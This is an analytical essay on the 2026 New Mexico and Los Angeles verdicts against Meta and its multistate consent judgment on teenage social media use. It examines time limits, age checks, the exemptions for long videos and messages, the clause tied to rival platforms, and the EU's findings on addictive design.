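On 24 March 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had violated the state's Unfair Practices Act 75,000 times. It imposed penalties of $375 million, or $5,000 per violation. A day later, PPC Land reports, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a combined $6 million against them. Snap and TikTok had settled that personal injury claim over addiction before trial, according to The Next Web's *Snap, YouTube, and TikTok settle school addiction lawsuit* (2026).

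The verdicts didn't require either company to change a feature. The Los Angeles award was $6 million, which Meta earns from advertising about every 13 minutes. But thousands of similar lawsuits were pending, and 3,000 awards of that size would cost $18 billion.

In the New Mexico case, the court then ordered Meta on 6 August to pay $567 million towards repairing the harm to young people and to cap use by under-18s' accounts at 90 hours a month. That averages three hours a day, though a teenager could still spend ten hours on Instagram on a Saturday. The cap does not change how the apps rank content.

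### What Meta agreed to do

Three weeks later Meta settled with the attorneys general of 47 states, the District of Columbia and three US territories. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers entered the deal as a consent judgment on 26 August. A consent judgment is a settlement that a court adopts as its own order, so the court can enforce the limits, as JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) explains. Meta admitted no liability, so the judgment doesn't establish that its products caused harm.

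The table lists the main changes for users under 18, with deadlines counted from 27 August.

| Measure | Deadline | Type of change |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses after 60 and 90 minutes of use in a day, and a notice after 15 minutes without a break | Late December 2026 | New default |
| Choice of a non-personalised feed | Late December 2026 | New option |
| Limit of two hours a day across Meta's apps | Late February 2027 | New default that only a parent can loosen |
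| Block from midnight to 6 a.m. | Late February 2027 | New default that only a parent can loosen |
| Hidden counts of likes and reactions | Late February 2027 | New default that only a parent can change |
| No filters that imitate cosmetic surgery | Late February 2027 | Removal of a feature |

Meta must also mute notifications at night and during school hours. Autoplay stays on by default, but teenagers can turn it off and parents can require it to stay off. Infinite scroll, which keeps loading new posts as a person scrolls, is unchanged. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, pointed this out to Bansal and Hendrix (2026) in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*.

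None of these measures changes what the recommender is built to maximise. The judgment comes closest by requiring Meta to interrupt repeated exposure to certain subjects, such as dieting, muscular bodies and emotional distress, where a single post is acceptable but a long run may be harmful. Meta says Instagram already does this. Within that restriction, Meta can keep ranking posts by predicted engagement. *Landmark Meta Settlement Targets Harmful Product Design*, a statement from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy research centre, concludes that the algorithmic feed is "largely untouched".

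The new defaults are much stronger than the optional tools Meta offered before. The institute notes that fewer than 1% of young US users were enrolled in parental supervision, according to internal data. If supervision stays that rare, almost no teenager will have a parent who can loosen the two-hour limit. But few teenagers will have a parent who switches them to a non-personalised feed either. (Supervision may become more common once teenagers have a reason to ask for it.)

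The limits also depend on Meta knowing who is a teenager, and many teenagers have registered as adults. Within a year Meta must start checking ages, either with a commercial method or with one of its own. A commercial method may mistake at most 10% of 16- and 17-year-olds and 3% of 13- to 15-year-olds for adults. For Meta's own methods, the limits are 14% and 7% at first, falling to 10% and 5% after two years. Anyone whose age Meta hasn't assessed within 14 days of opening an account, including some adults, will get a teenager's settings, whatever age they typed in.

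### Which changes were possible earlier

The deadlines suggest how difficult each change is. Meta has four months to introduce the pauses, six months for the time limits, a year for age checks, and two years to run a new model on all accounts to find children under 13. The changes with the shortest deadlines are mostly settings. Instagram had already hidden like counts in its Project Daisy test and had offered break reminders since 2021, so it could have made both the default years ago. That is less clear for age checks, because commercial methods may have become more accurate since Meta first discussed them.

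Several experts told Bansal and Hendrix that the settlement makes it harder for other platforms to argue that they can't introduce stricter measures. I think they are right about time limits and hidden likes. But the settlement is weaker evidence that Meta could have afforded these changes all along, because Meta agreed to them while facing a large damages claim. Platformer reports that Meta had warned the damages could reach $1.4 trillion.

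### Messaging and long videos don't count

The two-hour limit doesn't count time spent on messages, in settings or on long videos. A video counts as long if it runs at least 22 minutes and the uploader hasn't padded it to reach that length. Compilations of shorter clips don't qualify. A teenager who watches four 20-minute videos therefore uses 80 minutes of the allowance, but would use none of it by watching four long videos of 22 minutes each.

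Suppose a teenager now watches 150 minutes of Reels a day. Under the limit, she might watch 120 minutes of Reels and then two 25-minute videos. Meta would have complied, but she would be spending 20 more minutes a day on Instagram than before.

The judgment bars the app from suggesting a long video, a message or another Meta app when a teenager reaches the limit. But the limit itself does not stop Meta from recommending more long videos earlier in the day. PPC Land calls the exemption an explicit incentive to move teenagers' attention towards longer formats and the advertising they carry.

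That might not be a bad result. Someone who chooses a 25-minute documentary makes one decision, while someone watching short clips can be hooked again by each new one. But long videos can hold people's attention without giving them much, and the exemption depends only on length and padding, not on whether viewers are glad they watched.

The exemption for messages is easier to justify, since teenagers use them to arrange lifts home and talk to friends. During a block, Meta must stop teenagers from using a message to reach the rest of the app. However, strangers send teenagers unwanted messages, so moving time from the feed to messages could reduce the risk from the feed but increase the risk of unwanted contact.

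The two-hour daily limit weakens the incentive to make feeds harder to leave, but only for the heaviest users. Meta can't gain more feed time that day from a teenager who has reached the limit, but it can still gain another 80 minutes from one who would have stopped after 40. Instagram forecast that average use in 2026 would be under an hour a day, so many teenagers are probably well below the limit.

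### How the clause on rivals works

The judgment becomes stricter if Snap, TikTok and YouTube all become subject to equivalent duties, comparable age checks and at least five years of audits. The duties can come from a binding commitment with a state, a law with the same requirements, or voluntary adoption of the rules, certified by an independent auditor.

| | Without all three rivals | With all three rivals |
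|---|---|---|
| Daily limit | Two hours across Meta's apps | One hour per app, and two hours in total |
| Night block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
| Duration of the time limits | Five years | Full ten-year term |
| Meta's payments | About $12.2 billion | Up to about $17.2 billion |

The stricter daily limit mainly affects teenagers who prefer one app. Someone who spends 100 minutes on Instagram and 20 on Facebook would have to cut Instagram to 60, while someone who spends an hour on each would not have to cut either.

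The extra $5 billion also depends on rivals with annual profits above $10 billion owing the states at least as much as Meta's contingent payments. This would apply to Google, which owns YouTube, but not to Snap, whose profits are far below that. If a new app reaches 5 million American teenagers a month who spend an average of at least 30 minutes a day on it, that app would also have to accept the same duties before the stricter limits could apply.

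The clause gives rivals little reason to join. If TikTok stays out, it may pick up some of the time that teenagers can no longer spend on Instagram. The pressure has to come from the states, and California alone would receive about $662 million more over the ten years if the conditions were met. Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, calls this a "bounty" for imposing rules on Meta's competitors and says she has found no precedent for it.

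Two further terms tie Meta's duties to other deals. For two years, if Meta agrees to stricter time limits with any other state, it must give the 51 jurisdictions the same limits. If one of those jurisdictions gives Snap, TikTok or YouTube easier terms on time limits, age checks or accountability, that jurisdiction must adjust Meta's terms to match.

### Meta's reason and its critics' reading

The argument for binding Meta's rivals as well as Meta rests on the claim, in Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026), that "when teens are restricted on one app, they simply move to another." Meta appealed to TikTok and YouTube but not to Snap, although the stricter limits can't take effect without Snap.

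Critics object to more than Meta's commercial interest in equal restrictions. Swift and Dinzeo (2026) write in *Meta's $17bn settlement with US states puts TikTok, Snap, YouTube on notice* that the deal could push rivals into the same regime while leaving Meta's core recommendation business mostly intact. Platformer describes the five-year expiry as a threat to undo safety features if rivals don't follow.

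These readings are compatible with Meta's. If teenagers do move to TikTok when Instagram restricts them, a rule that applies to all platforms protects both the teenagers and Meta's business. Kelly Stonelake, a former Meta employee who now campaigns for children's online safety, accepted that voluntary action by one company isn't enough, but asked why it took a court case to get Meta to say so.

Meta's opposition to another common rule is hard to reconcile with the idea that only fear of rivals keeps it from restraining its feed, because the rule would bind its rivals too. In November 2025 Meta sued to block a California law that restricts personalised feeds for minors, as did Google. Meta (2025) argued in its complaint that the law violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech. On 5 August 2026, Meta and TikTok lost a case in which a federal judge ruled that minors' algorithmic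 feeds are not protected speech. Meta may have had a sincere constitutional objection, but its positions on the two rules also fit a company that will accept common limits on time more readily than limits on personalised ranking.

Meta's accounts suggest that it didn't consider the rivals likely to join. It said it would record a legal expense of about $10 billion for the agreement in the third quarter of 2026. If I discount the guaranteed payments at an assumed 5% a year, they are worth about $10.2 billion today, so the charge seems to leave out the contingent $5 billion. US accounting rules would have required Meta to record that payment if it was probable and Meta could estimate it. This evidence is only suggestive, because Meta may have recorded part of the cost earlier.

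### TikTok's deal with Alabama

By early December 2026, there was no sign that all three rivals had accepted equivalent duties. TikTok reached its first settlement with a state, Alabama, in late September. Jones (2026), in *TikTok reaches first state settlement over teen safety claims*, reports that Alabama will receive at least $100 million, and up to $300 million if 40 other attorneys general sign similar agreements within a set time. Keller puts the guaranteed amount at $116.2 million.

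TikTok has copied Meta's method of giving officials a financial interest in further deals. It also copied some of the wording of Meta's product commitments, but Keller considers TikTok's version fairly weak compared with Meta's. If Keller is right, other states that sign TikTok's deal may collect money without making Meta's stricter limits any more likely.

Alabama's deal with TikTok could weaken Meta's duties in the state. Alabama is among the states that settled with Meta, so if it gave TikTok easier terms on time limits, age checks or accountability, Meta could demand equally favourable treatment there. The outcome depends on which of TikTok's commitments are weaker and on how the parties compare two long, differently worded agreements.

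Snap, TikTok and YouTube had also settled a school district's addiction lawsuit before Meta's trial with the states. Those settlements alone wouldn't count under the clause on rivals, because they weren't commitments to a state.

### The feed option required in Europe

The European Union's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, requires the largest services to offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to predict someone's interests. Companies can keep the personalised version as the default.

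The Knight-Georgetown Institute writes that this option has been available in the EU for years without measurable evidence that it improves young people's satisfaction or well-being. The institute gives no usage figures. The lack of evidence could mean that hardly anyone chooses the feed, that it doesn't help those who do, or that nobody has measured its effects well enough.

Low use is a plausible explanation because so few people have used other optional tools. If 2% of teenagers chose a chronological feed and this cut their time in the app by 20%, the total time teenagers spend in it would fall by 0.4%. The 2% and 20% are invented, though 20% is within the range of past experiments.

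The American settlement is meant to make the choice more visible. Meta must offer teenagers the non-personalised feed when it identifies a new teen account, and again every 90 days unless they turn off the reminders. Meta must not preselect either answer. This should attract more users than a hard-to-find menu setting, but the institute warns that the non-personalised feed may be spammy or repetitive. A chronological feed isn't necessarily safer either. In the 2020 election experiment, it increased the share of content from untrustworthy sources.

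The institute would have preferred an order to design feeds that best serve young users, but that would be much harder to enforce. An inspector can open a teenager's account and see whether the like counts are hidden. To find out whether the ranking serves that teenager's interests, the inspector would need the company's weights, its target metrics and an agreed measure of those interests. This may help explain why regulators and courts have so far relied mainly on limits and options.

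### Europe's findings on addictive design

The EU may eventually require more. On 10 July 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook breaches the Digital Services Act, which the Commission enforces against the largest platforms. It named infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and personalised recommender systems. In April it had separately made a preliminary finding that the two apps failed to keep out children under 13. If a final decision confirms a breach, the Commission could fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, or about $14 billion at its current rate of advertising revenue.

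The American judgment silences notifications at certain hours, but for autoplay and personalised recommendations it gives teenagers and their parents a choice and leaves the existing default in place. PPC Land is therefore generous in saying that the judgment now addresses three of those four features.

Of the measures here, only the July findings directly challenge personalised ranking as a default part of the product. They are also the least certain, because Meta can contest them before the Commission decides. The Commission could accept a more visible opt-out, require a different default or press for changes to the ranking itself, and these outcomes would affect Meta's business very differently.

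### What is known so far about the effects

As of early December 2026, none of the deadlines in the table had passed, so it is too early to tell whether the American settlement works. The parties were supposed to choose an independent auditor by about 26 October. Neither Meta nor the states appear to have announced an appointment, but they may have made one privately.

The auditor will have access to raw data, internal documents and staff. Meta must supply figures on how the pauses affect teenagers who use its apps for at least 60 or 90 minutes a day. Those figures could show what Instagram's well-being team wasn't able to test with Take a Break. But the public will see only summaries of the auditor's reports, and the first is due more than a year after the settlement. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute told Bansal and Hendrix that parents therefore won't be able to judge the underlying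 data themselves.

The auditor could also confirm that Meta introduced every pause and limit, but that wouldn't show that teenagers were better off. Béjar, who testified at the trial, wants "effectiveness obligations", with independent measurement of the harm young people experience. The judgment forbids Meta from making misleading claims about how well its safety tools work. However, the auditor won't check this, and enforcing it requires the consent of a majority of a six-member committee of attorneys general's offices.

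Australia bans under-16s from social media, and Meta said in August 2026 that it had removed access to 756,000 accounts there in seven months to comply. The figure shows that Meta can find and block a large number of accounts, but it doesn't measure how many children stopped using Instagram, opened another account or moved to a different app.

The American settlement may allow a better test of Meta's claim that restricted teenagers simply move to other apps, because Meta's obligations apply only in the places that signed. Florida didn't sign and was still suing Meta in November. If Meta doesn't introduce the same limits there, researchers could compare teenagers' total phone use in Florida with that in neighbouring Georgia and Alabama, before and after February 2027. Differences in state law and TikTok's deal with Alabama would complicate the comparison. But Meta's claim would look much stronger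 if time on Instagram fell in Georgia and time on TikTok rose by the same amount, and it would be wrong if most of the lost time didn't reappear on other apps.
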